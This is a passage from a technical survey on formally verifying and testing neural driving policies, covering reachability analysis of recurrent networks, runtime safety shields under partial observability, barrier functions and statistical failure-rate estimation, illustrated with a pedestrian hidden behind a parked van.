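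Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, dispute some of these proofs. The invariant tool had reported the smaller network robust on all 25 test inputs at every horizon up to 20 ticks, but they found counterexamples for 12 of those inputs at 20 ticks. The tool also still reported robustness for all 25 when they allowed changes a hundred times larger. If both teams checked the same property, one of the implementations must be wrong, and the second finding suggests the error is in the invariant tool. The theory behind invariants is unaffected, but the 67% figure may be too high. Running the network on the counterexample usually settles such a dispute easily, so a team that relies on a proof tool should also search for violations with a separate tool.

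### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

Star sets keep the connections between quantities that interval bounds lose. A star consists of a centre, several directions and linear constraints on how far one can move in each direction. In the braking example, the starting speed above target is $1.5 + 0.5\,\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. After three ticks,

$$m = 0.375 + 0.125\,\alpha, \qquad v = -0.375 - 0.125\,\alpha.$$

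The same $\alpha$ appears in both, so the star gives the exact range of $v$, −0.5 to −0.25.

At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star into one part where the unit is on and one where it is off. With $n$ memory units and $T$ ticks, the memory alone can produce up to $2^{nT}$ stars. In Tran and colleagues' experiments on the smaller network, ten of the 25 inputs needed only one star at 20 ticks. The worst input needed 3 stars at 5 ticks, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and its running time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. If the number of stars kept growing at that rate, about 1.6 times per tick, it would reach around $10^{41}$ after 200 ticks. On average, the exact method was still about ten times faster than unrolling at 20 ticks.

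The approximate version doesn't split. If the input $x$ to a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, it allows any output $y$ in the triangle

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

With the input range from the braking example, −0.5 to 1.25, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.36 at $x = 0$, where the true output is 0. The tightness of the triangles depends on $l$ and $u$, which the method can compute by optimization or estimate quickly. For a network with two layers of four memory units at 20 ticks, optimization proved 21 of 25 cases and took 509 seconds on average, while quick estimation proved 12 and took 0.43 seconds.

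A hybrid zonotope can represent many convex sets in one object. It has a centre, continuous variables between −1 and 1, and binary variables equal to −1 or 1, with linear equations constraining the variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this form for ReLU networks. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of unstable ReLUs, whereas a list of stars could double with each one. Much of the computation moves to the final check, because finding out whether the set contains an unsafe state requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

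Zhang and Xu compute the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to at tick $t$. For the braking car at tick 3, these pairs are $(s, -0.25\,s)$, where $s$ is the starting speed above target. Restricting the starting speed to the range 1 to 2 gives the forward set, −0.5 to −0.25. Restricting the speed at tick 3 instead gives the backward set, the starting states that lead to a chosen outcome. If more than 0.4 m/s below the target counts as unsafe, the unsafe starts are those above 1.6 m/s. A developer can then run the network from one of them to see what goes wrong.

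To save time, the method can treat some ReLUs exactly and use triangles for the others. It ranks the unstable ReLUs at all layers and ticks by the area of their triangles, $-lu/2$, and treats those with the largest areas exactly, up to a limit the user sets. Raising the limit never makes the set looser, and the result is exact once the limit covers every unstable ReLU.

Their main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with four memory units models the carts, and one with eight controls them. They computed reachable sets up to the fifth step, which covers less than half a second. The number of unstable ReLUs rose from three at the second step to nine at the fifth, so nine binary variables gave exact sets. They also computed looser sets with two binary variables. They didn't publish run times, so it is unclear how much time the looser sets save.

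### From test networks to driving networks

The largest recurrent networks in these experiments are far smaller than those in cars.

| Method | System | Memory units | Longest horizon in the main tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrolling | pendulum controller | 16 | 8 ticks | 0.7 s, or up to 693 s with the larger encoding |
| invariant inference | speaker recognition | 2 to 8 | 20 ticks | median 5.4 s, longest 5,701 s |
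| approximate stars | speaker recognition | 2 to 8 | 20 ticks | average 0.1 to 509 s at 20 ticks, depending on the network |
| hybrid zonotopes | two carts | 8, plus 4 in the cart model | 5 steps | not published |

The GRU in the rebuilt openpilot network had 512 memory components, 32 times as many as the pendulum controller, and a ten-second crossing lasts 200 ticks. The speaker tests were also easier because they allowed only tiny changes around one fixed input. A driving claim has to cover every sequence of readings in its domain, which would probably make many more ReLUs unstable.

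GRUs and LSTMs are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size, because their gates apply sigmoid and tanh functions and multiply variables together. Exact methods for ReLUs don't apply to them, so a verifier has to over-approximate each gate at every time step. Jacoby et al. and Tran et al. both leave these networks to future work. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies star sets to LSTMs, but an audio classifier's outputs, unlike a driving policy's, don't affect its later inputs. Neural circuit policies are closer to a manageable size, but their differential equations need other reachability tools.

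A controller that makes more decisions per second is harder to verify, even over a drive of the same length. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that each step adds approximation error, so earlier methods could guarantee safety only over a smaller region when the controller ran faster. The paper studies a network without memory that steers a taxiing aircraft, which earlier work had verified at one decision per second. Its method covers continuous control by dividing the aircraft's positions and headings into cells and replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error allowance. It then builds a graph of the possible moves between cells, which can support a safety claim with no time limit.

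Camera images raise a further problem because the verifier needs a description of every image the car might see. In the taxiing work, a second network generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation. The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. Any proof covers only the images this generator can produce.

For driving, it may be more practical to start with an invariant of the road state. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for straight-line highway driving. It derives constraints on the car's control that keep it safe whatever the values of parameters such as braking power, using a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It then checks trained networks against these constraints. The guarantees have no time limit, and for two networks the analysis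 characterized all the unsafe behaviours.

With a recurrent policy, the same check would have to hold for every memory value that can occur, but a crude bound on the memory might be enough, such as the range from −1 to 1 for a GRU. If the network satisfies the constraints for every memory value in that range, the verifier doesn't have to track the memory over time. A policy trained in the ordinary way may well fail this test, because the range includes memory values that would never occur on the road.

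### Adding sensor error and a warm start

In the cart example, the controller receives the true state of the carts and its memory starts at zero. Akintunde and colleagues allow incomplete observations in their formal model, but their pendulum controller also received the full state. When a car reaches the van, its observations contain sensor errors and earlier driving has already filled its memory, which is called a warm start. Sensor errors and a warm start both enlarge the reachable set, as the braking example shows.

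| Assumptions | Lowest value of $v$ at tick 3 |
|---|---|
| exact readings, memory starts at 0 | −0.50 |
| each speed reading off by up to 0.2 m/s | −0.75 |
| memory starts anywhere from 0 to 1 | −0.75 |
| both | −1.00 |

Hybrid zonotopes can include both effects in principle. Zhang and Xu note that their method extends easily to other starting memories, and a verifier could represent sensor error with new bounded variables at each tick. Choosing which starting memories to include is harder. A set recorded on test drives may miss some memories that can occur, while an invariant covers them all. The box found earlier allows any starting memory up to 2, but it assumes exact readings. With errors of up to 0.2 m/s, a similar argument gives a box in which $v$ can fall to −2.4. That box doesn't prove the 2 m/s requirement, though a tighter invariant might.

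The cart model is itself a trained network, so a proof about real carts would also need a bound on that model's errors.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, make sensor error the central part of the problem. The controller acts on an estimate $\hat x = x + e$ of the true state $x$, where the error $e$ can take any value within stated bounds. The analysis treats the error as an opponent who always picks the most harmful value. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive outside the failure region, such as the distance to an obstacle. The method computes the smallest margin that the opponent can force between now and the end of the horizon $T$:

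$$V(x, t) = \min_{e(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau \in [t, T]} \ell\bigl(x(\tau)\bigr).$$

A starting state is safe if $V$ is positive. The computation works backwards from $T$ on a grid of states. For a simple controller, it can find the worst error at each grid point exactly. For a neural network, a separate tool first bounds the actions the network could output for any estimate within the error bounds, and the opponent may pick any action in that range.

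In one case study, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimated its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula set the steering. Lin and colleagues set the error bounds from the network's errors on test images. When the bounds covered up to 99.68% of those errors, the aircraft's starting state was provably safe. At 99.7% coverage, the original controller was no longer safe, but controllers with different steering gains were. Each computation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points.

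The other study examined a rover that navigates in the dark, with a position error that grows by 0.1 metres per second until the rover turns on its headlights. Bounding the outputs of its neural controller took about 30 minutes, and the backward computation another 20 seconds. The result also showed how long the rover could safely drive before it needed the lights. On a simpler rover task, the star-based tool NNV 2.0 produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, because its errors accumulated from step to step.

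None of these controllers has memory, and the method would be hard to extend to a recurrent policy. The memory would have to become part of the state, and with 100 grid points per dimension, each memory unit would make the grid 100 times larger. Three road variables and eight memory units would need $10^{22}$ points. The approach suits a policy that acts on a position estimate from a separate tracker, provided someone can bound the tracker's error in every situation the claim covers. A bound on position error doesn't cover pedestrians the tracker fails to detect.

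### Combining worst-case sets with probabilities

A reachable set shows what can happen but not how often. At the van, a pedestrian can produce three blanks. If a policy drives on after three blanks, any correct reachable set for it contains a collision, whether the collision probability is 0.0064 or 0.04.

The difference also appears in the rover study. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state, but the runs missed many states that the worst-case analysis correctly identified as unsafe. A collision from those states may require a long series of unlucky errors, so a probabilistic safety claim could still hold there. A worst-case proof, however, doesn't apply once an error exceeds the assumed bounds. If each image independently has a 0.32% chance of such an error, and the aircraft processes ten images per second, at least one will occur in 47% of 20-second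 runs. The aircraft may still stay on the runway in most of those runs, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Some tools are beginning to combine the two kinds of analysis. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) uses probabilistic star sets, which attach probabilities to the values in a star, to estimate how likely a violation is.

A team can also analyze the network and the perception errors separately. Reachability analysis suits properties of the policy that should always hold, such as "if any of the three readings is a glimpse, the car stops". Suppose the team proves this property of the original network for every memory the car could have when it arrives at the van. Then a collision requires a pedestrian and three blanks, so the earlier bounds for the three-blank controller also hold for the network. These are 0.0064 with independent misses and 0.01 under the perception contract for the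 whole sequence. The proof about the network doesn't involve probabilities, and the perception team can estimate the chance of three blanks without knowing anything about the network's memory.

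## Overriding unsafe actions at run time with a tracked belief

A team can also guarantee safety by adding a shield, without proving anything about the network. The shield is a separate program that tracks what could be on the road, works out which actions are safe, and replaces any unsafe action the network proposes with a safe one. In the van example, the shield stops the car after a glimpse, so nobody has to prove that the network would. The guarantee holds for any network, but it depends entirely on the shield's model of the road.

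### Tracking which road states are possible

The simplest shields track only the belief support. Suppose the support is $B$, the car takes action $a$, and observation $o'$ arrives. The new support is

$$B' = \{\, s' : O(o' \mid s') > 0 \ \text{and}\ T(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \ \text{for some}\ s \in B \,\}.$$

This is the belief update with every probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible".

A belief support is winning if some policy that starts from it has no chance of reaching a bad road state, such as a collision. A policy that rules out collisions from one belief also rules them out from any other belief with the same support, because both beliefs allow the same runs and differ only in how likely those runs are.

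A winning region $W$ is a set of winning supports. To find one, a program can start with every support that contains no bad state. It then removes any support from which each action has at least one possible observation that leads out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the support inside the region:

$$\nu(B) = \{\, a : B' \in W \ \text{for every observation}\ o' \ \text{that can follow}\ a \,\}.$$

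A shield can also account for the need to get past the van. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, compute regions from which the agent can both avoid the bad states and reach a goal with probability 1. A shield built from such a region blocks actions that lead to dead ends, but it guarantees arrival only if the policy is "fair", meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in any situation that keeps recurring. A policy that chooses at random among all permitted actions is fair, but a trained network that always picks the same action in the same situation usually isn't, and it could wait behind the van for ever. For such a network, the shield guarantees only that the car avoids the bad states.

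### Computing the region

With $n$ road states there are up to $2^n - 1$ belief supports, and the computation takes exponential time in the worst case. To avoid listing the supports, Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to look for simple policies that win from some of them, building on an encoding from *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015). A later policy only has to reach a support from which an earlier one wins, and the program can then switch to the earlier policy. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program needs to store only the winning supports that aren't contained in larger ones.

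The method finished each of the 12 grid problems it was tested on in under 13 minutes. One problem had 13,021 states, the most of any, and another had only 816 states but about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ belief supports. A model checker working directly on the supports finished only three of the 12 within the 15-minute limit. The faster method may miss some winning supports, but a shield with a smaller region blocks more actions and never permits an unsafe one.

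The planner in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) stores only the winning region, not a table of permitted actions. Whenever it considers an action, it checks whether the resulting belief supports belong to the region.

### Shields around learning agents

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, applied these shields to agents that learn by trial and error. The six grid tasks had 37 to 5,976 states, and computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds. One of the five learning algorithms used an LSTM with 40 memory units, and the shield works the same way for it as for the others. The results below are for the REINFORCE algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

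| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| throughout | 0 | 0 |
| suddenly removed after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| gradually removed after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The shield often helped learning too. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with it. When Carr and colleagues gave the agents the belief support as an extra input but did not block any actions, the agents learned faster but still made unsafe choices. A driving network that is given a good belief therefore still needs a shield to block unsafe actions.

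To guarantee avoidance, the theorems behind the shield only require the model to include every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious but not unsafe. To guarantee reaching a goal, the theorems require the model to have exactly the right transitions. If it wrongly includes the possibility that the pedestrian walks away, the shield may let the car wait for a pedestrian who never leaves.

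The dangerous mistake is to leave out something possible, including a possible sensor reading. Suppose a modeller sets the miss rate at close range to zero because no test run showed a miss. A single blank reading then removes the pedestrian from the belief's support, and the shield permits full speed.

### Shields for larger models

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a model into regions, computes a shield for each, and permits an action only if every regional shield permits it. Each regional model includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block an exit that leads straight into a bad state. On a task with 10,368 states, this reduced the computing time from 1,510 to 213 seconds. On one with 49,235 states, the regional shields took 4,601 seconds to compute, while computing a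 single shield timed out. The shielded agents again had no violations.

The paper's abstract refers to environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other methods can handle, but among the models whose sizes the paper lists, the largest with regional shields has only about five times as many states as the largest with a single shield. The researchers also chose the regions by hand. The approach seems well suited to a street with thirty parked vans, since each van has only a few states, although together they have a billion. But the street would have to be divided carefully, because an action that is safe in one region could leave the car where the next region's shield permits no action.

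Grids and lists of states don't suit continuous positions and steering angles. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, describe uncertainty with formulas instead. In their example, a robot has to fly through one of two doors in a wall, at altitudes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It receives one altitude reading from a beacon. The reading is either one unit too high or one unit too low, and the robot never learns which. It only has to remember the reading and update it as it climbs or descends. Its true altitude is always one unit above or below the updated reading $w$. If $w$ is between 1 and 2 when the robot reaches the wall, both $w - 1$ and $w + 1$ are inside a door, so it gets through safely without knowing which door it has used.

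A shield's memory may summarize the possible road states, but the summary must contain every possible state and exclude enough impossible ones for the safety proof to work. In the example, the looser summary "the altitude is within one unit of $w$" is true, but it includes altitudes at which the robot would hit the wall, so the proof fails.

The tool Verena first uses short safe runs to determine which quantities a controller should remember, then computes the actions. It solved 29 of 30 problems in robot navigation, drone altitude control, lander descent and network congestion, either by finding a safe controller or by proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds. Verena produces a complete controller rather than a shield, but its set of safe memory values could serve as a winning region. A shield could then permit any action after which every possible reading leads to another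 safe memory value.

### The price of certainty at the van

The belief support at the van always includes a pedestrian, so a worst-case shield never lets the car pass at 30 km/h. It allows only speeds from which the car can stop for anyone who steps out. If the brakes respond after half a second and then decelerate the car at 6 m/s², it needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 metres from 2 m/s. At 2 m/s, a 20-metre stretch beside the van takes 10 seconds instead of 2.4, so passing twenty vans adds about two and a half minutes to a trip.

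A shield that tracks the full belief can accept a small risk instead. It lets the car go at speed only when the probability of a pedestrian is below a threshold. If the belief is correct and the network has no information beyond the tracker's readings, the fraction of passes at speed that end in a collision equals the average belief when the car goes. Suppose the car decides after three readings and the threshold is 0.05. It then goes only after three blank readings, when the belief is 0.0082. This happens in 77.8% of crossings, so the collision probability is again $0.778 \times 0.0082 = 0.0064$.

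The same threshold is too high if the network can choose when to go, because a single blank lowers the belief to 0.045. A network that sets off as soon as the shield permits, after one blank, has a collision probability of at least $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. A verifier who doesn't want to analyse the network must therefore consider the worst policy the shield permits.

### Bounding every policy at once

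Bork and colleagues developed a way to compute an upper bound on the probability that any policy, with any amount of memory, reaches a given set of states. It treats each belief as a state of a new, fully observable model. There are usually infinitely many beliefs, so the method simplifies the model in two ways that can only raise the result:

- It stops exploring at some beliefs and substitutes the highest probability that a policy could achieve there if it saw the true state.
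- It replaces other beliefs with a weighted mixture of nearby beliefs on a fixed grid. The highest achievable probability is a convex function of the belief, so its value at any point is at most the weighted average of the values at the surrounding grid points.

An ordinary model checker can then solve the finite model, and the method refines the grid where the approximation is coarse.

Most of the benchmarks measure the probability of reaching a goal, but the probability of a collision is calculated the same way. On a refuelling task with 208 states, a policy that observed the full state could succeed with probability 0.98. For policies limited to the actual observations, the method calculated an exact maximum of 0.67. On a version with 470 states, it ran out of memory with an upper bound of 0.58, and the best policy found succeeded with probability 0.45.

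Such a bound is useless for an unrestricted driving policy, because the worst policy at the van ignores the readings and drives on, with a collision probability of 0.1. The bound becomes informative once a shield has removed the worst actions, although Bork and colleagues don't combine the two. To combine them, a verifier can add the shield's tracked value to the model as something every policy can observe, and then delete the blocked actions. Making the permitted actions depend directly on the belief would break the convexity argument, because the chance of a collision would drop suddenly to zero at the threshold. The tracked value must also come from a finite set, so the shield could round the probability of a pedestrian up to the next point on a grid.

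The van example is small enough to calculate the worst case by hand. In the rows marked "whenever", the car may take any number of readings, and the pedestrian does not move.

| When the shield permits speed | Highest collision probability of any policy |
|---|---|
| always | 0.1 |
| whenever the belief is below 0.05 | 0.042 |
| after the third reading only, if the belief is below 0.05 | 0.0064 |
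| whenever the belief is below 0.01 | 0.0073 |

A threshold of 0.01 always meets the limit of 0.01 because the car can go only if the belief has fallen below 0.01 at some tick. The readings alone determine the first such tick, and at that tick the average probability of a pedestrian is below 0.01. So when the shield first permits speed, a pedestrian is there in fewer than 1% of crossings. The network can make the car go later or not at all, but it can't raise this figure, even if it receives camera images that the tracker doesn't use.

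If pedestrians can arrive while the car waits, the argument does not cover a network that receives more information than the tracker, because such a network could in principle act at the worst moments. The bound still holds if the network receives only the tracker's readings and the tracker's model includes arrivals.

Waiting also makes this shield less obstructive than the latch, which stops needlessly in 12.8% of crossings. When nobody is behind the van, the belief is certain to fall below 0.01 eventually, after 3.75 readings on average.

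### Barrier functions for continuous control

Braking and steering vary continuously, so a shield that lists permitted actions suits them poorly. Control engineers instead use a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, with a rule that limits how fast $h$ may fall as it approaches zero.

Suppose a car must be able to stop before a point $d$ metres ahead. Its speed is $v$ and its strongest braking is $a$, so its spare distance is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. The rule is

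$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h,$$

where $\kappa$ determines how early the car has to react. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, then $dh/dt = -v - vu/a$, and the rule becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $d = 10$ metres, $v = 8$ m/s, $a = 5$ m/s² and $\kappa = 1$ per second, the spare distance is 3.6 metres and the car must brake at at least 2.75 m/s². If the network outputs only 1 m/s² of braking, the filter raises it to 2.75 m/s², the nearest permitted value. With several controls, finding the nearest permitted combination is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

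A belief control barrier function applies the same idea to the belief instead of the true state. If the estimate of $d$ has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the filter can use 8.8 metres, which the true distance exceeds with 99% probability. The spare distance then falls to 2.4 metres and the required braking rises to about 3.5 m/s², so the car has to brake earlier when its estimate is less certain.

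### From each instant to the whole mission

The 99% in this example applies at each instant. The probability that the car stays safe for a whole drive can be lower, because a rare error has many chances to occur. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, identify this as the main limitation of earlier belief barrier functions, including their own group's.

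The three-blank controller at the van has the same problem. It meets the limit of 0.01 for one crossing, but over twenty independent crossings its collision probability is $1 - (1 - 0.0064)^{20} = 0.12$. To keep the trip below 0.01, each crossing's collision probability can be only about 0.0005. The car would have to wait for six blanks instead of three, which gives 0.0004 per van and 0.008 for the trip. Needless stops would rise from 12.8% to 23.8% of crossings. If the crossings aren't independent, a verifier can still add up their collision probabilities to get an upper bound for the trip, which is 0.128 for the original controller.

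Vahs and colleagues obtain guarantees over a finite horizon with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs very few assumptions. It works with a score for each run. As an illustration, let the score be the furthest that the car intrudes into its safety margin at any time during a mission. The team simulates $k$ missions, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position

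$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil .$$

A new mission's score is at or below this value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Because each score covers a whole mission, the guarantee does too. The method needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ runs, which is 99 for $\delta = 0.01$ and nearly ten million for $\delta = 10^{-7}$. The simulated missions must also come from the same distribution as the real one. If the simulations start from a wrong belief, the guarantee may not hold on the road.

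Their full system has separate controllers for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe. They argue that a single planner handles these tasks poorly because safety needs very fast reactions, while gathering information needs a longer look ahead. The information controller learns to reduce a measure of uncertainty over time. In hardware tests, a robot worked out its position by bumping into walls. A car would have to gather information differently, for example by edging out to see past the van. The safety filter ran in real time on beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers.

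### Overrides in driving systems

Researchers working on shields for driving have mostly assumed that the road state is known to the car. Maxime Bouton and colleagues developed a learning method for driving with probabilistic guarantees in 2019, but Carr and colleagues list it among the approaches that don't account for partial observability. For an occluded junction, a verifier would have to add a tracker for unseen traffic, as in the van example.

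Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, correct an existing driving network only where it needs help. They define two sets of road states. In the feasible set, the original policy stays safe for ever. In the recoverable set it would eventually fail, but a corrected policy can bring the car safely back to the feasible set. The edited policy is

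$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s),$$

where $\delta(s)$ is a learned correction and $g(s)$ is a gate with the value 0 or 1. The gate opens when the car enters the recoverable set and closes when it is back in the feasible set, so in ordinary driving the network's output doesn't change at all. Training rewards quick recovery. A safe return after $\tau$ ticks scores $\beta^\tau$, so with $\beta = 0.95$ a return after ten ticks scores 0.60, and a collision scores 0.

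In simulations of urban driving from the nuPlan benchmark, this reduced safety incidents by 48%, but it does not guarantee safety. The theory assumes a known road state, predictable dynamics and exact sets, while the implementation estimates both sets with neural networks. Some of the remaining incidents may also have started in situations from which no policy could recover.

Applying the method to a recurrent policy would require tracking the policy's memory along with the road state, because whether the policy is about to fail depends on both. With a pedestrian behind the van, for example, the latch is safe if its memory is at "alert" and unsafe if it is at "clear". The feasible set would therefore have to contain pairs of road states and memory values, as the product chain does.

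At the Japanese summit in September 2026, a PwC consultant described hybrid systems as the mainstream of current development in industry. In these systems, conventional rules handle safety constraints and an end-to-end model judges the situation. In NVIDIA's design from the same event, an arbitration layer chooses in real time between trajectories from the conventional and reasoning stacks. The account by 日経ビジネス電子版 Special gives neither the rule for choosing nor any failure rates.

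The collision probability depends on how the arbitration layer chooses between the two stacks' trajectories. Suppose a pedestrian is behind the van with probability 0.1, and each stack then proposes to drive on in 6.4% of crossings. If the stacks' errors are independent and the layer always picks the slower trajectory, a collision requires both stacks to be wrong, and its probability is $0.1 \times 0.064^2 = 0.0004$. If the layer always picks the faster trajectory, one wrong stack is enough, and the probability rises to 0.0124, compared with 0.0064 for either stack alone. If the same obstruction causes both stacks to err in the same crossings, the probability is 0.0064 under either rule, so adding the second stack doesn't reduce the risk. An arbitration layer can guarantee safety only if at least one proposal is always safe and the layer can identify it.

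### What can defeat the guarantee

With a shield, engineers must verify the tracker instead of the network's memory. This is an improvement because they can read the tracker's model and test each number in it, but a wrong model can still permit a collision. Suppose a shield uses the threshold of 0.01, but its tracker starts with a pedestrian probability of 0.01 instead of the true 0.1. One blank lowers the tracker's belief to 0.004, so the shield lets the car go when the true collision probability is 0.04. An obstruction that persists from tick to tick can cause the same failure.

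If the team knows a range for each error rate, the tracker can compute a deliberately high belief. For a miss rate between 0.3 and 0.5, it uses 0.5 as the chance that a pedestrian produces a blank and 0.7 as the chance of a glimpse. These don't add up to 1, but each is the highest value in its range, so the tracked probability is never below the correct one. The car then needs four blanks in a row instead of three, and the collision probability stays below 0.01 for every miss rate in the range. This is an easy way to protect against uncertainty about rates, but it doesn't help with errors that depend on one another.

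Approximate tracking weakens the guarantee further. In a particle filter, a rare but important road state may have no sample. After three blanks the probability of a pedestrian is 0.0082, so if the filter draws 100 new samples independently, the chance that none includes the pedestrian is 44%. With 1,000 samples it is 0.03%. A shield that takes the belief support from such a filter can therefore treat a possible pedestrian as impossible, and later updates can't correct this unless the filter has a way to reintroduce lost states. For worst-case shields, the tracker should replace samples with sets that include every possible state, even if they also include some impossible ones.

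The shield also needs at least one safe action to permit. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and first detects the van 8 metres ahead, it can't stop in the available distance, and a worst-case shield has no action it can permit. The guarantee applies only if the car starts inside the winning region, so the shield must slow the car wherever a van could be hidden, before one comes into view. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example on a level crossing or in a motorway lane. The fallback there may have to be to keep driving, and the model has to include the danger from traffic behind.

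Overrides also feed the network's memory sequences that it never saw in training, so its proposed actions may get worse. This can't cause a forbidden collision as long as the shield is active and its model is right, because the guarantee covers every policy. But it may well cause more overrides, jerky driving or a car that gets stuck. None of the studies above measured this effect in a driving network. The closest evidence is from the gridworlds, where agents came to depend on their shield and had far more violations when it was removed suddenly than when it was removed gradually.

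Training the network with the same shield that the car will use is a sensible precaution, because the training then includes overridden actions. The software must also feed the action that the car actually took into both the tracker and the network's memory update. If the network receives its rejected proposal instead, its memory could record that the car kept driving when it had braked.

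## Estimating failure rates from closed-loop tests and road data

Many driving networks are too large for the proofs described so far, and a shield can fail if its model of the road is wrong. A team can still run the whole driving system in closed loop, so that each action changes what the sensors receive next, and count the failures. This test requires no access to the network's internals and gives a statistical bound on the failure probability under the conditions tested.

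### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 0.01 or more, the chance of 299 clean runs is at most $0.99^{299} = 0.0495$, so a team that sees 299 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.01. In general it needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

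clean runs, or about 3 million for a limit of one in a million. For other confidence levels, the 3 becomes $-\ln\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, as *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) explains. Small tests prove very little. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, 20 clean trials only show that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and 50 show that it is below 5.8%.

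If $k$ runs fail, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the failure probability $p$ at which there would be a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.01 takes 473 runs if one fails, or 628 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify reinforcement-learning policies as black boxes. The team has to fix the number of runs in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until the bound looks good. If it changes the network after a failure, it has to restart the count.

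A zero-failure test also rejects many policies that meet the limit. The latch at the van has a collision probability of 0.0064, so it has a 15% chance of completing 299 crossings without a collision. To have an 80% chance of showing that the latch meets the limit, the team would need about 4,000 crossings and a rule that allows some collisions.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If a team makes 299 runs past 30 different vans, and the van's shape determines whether the car collides, the team has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%. The simulator matters just as much, because if it draws the detector's misses independently, the tests can't show the effect of persistent obstructions, however many crossings the team runs.

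### Importance sampling

In most random crossings nobody is behind the van, so they reveal little about collisions. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability of a run's random events $x$, and $g(x)$ their probability in the simulation. Each failure counts with weight $f(x)/g(x)$ instead of 1:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

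On average this gives the correct failure probability, provided that $g$ is above zero for every failure that can really happen.

Suppose the team puts a pedestrian behind the van in half of the crossings instead of a tenth, and raises the miss rate from 0.4 to 0.8. The latch now collides in $0.5 \times 0.8^3 = 25.6\%$ of runs. Each collision has weight $(0.1/0.5) \times (0.4/0.8)^3 = 0.025$, so the estimated collision rate is still $0.256 \times 0.025 = 0.0064$. The estimate reaches the same precision with about 1/53 as many runs.

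Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, estimated how often a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking would hit a vehicle that cuts in front of it. They modelled the cut-ins on about 174,000 recorded lane changes from Ann Arbor, Michigan, then searched for a riskier distribution of gaps and closing speeds. They estimated the crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, from about 4,020 simulated miles. Ordinary driving would have taken 47.1 million miles, about 11,700 times as many.

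Part of this gain comes from skipping the uneventful miles between lane changes. For close encounters, the total gain was a factor of 2,770, but importance sampling contributed only a factor of 16, by reducing the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364.

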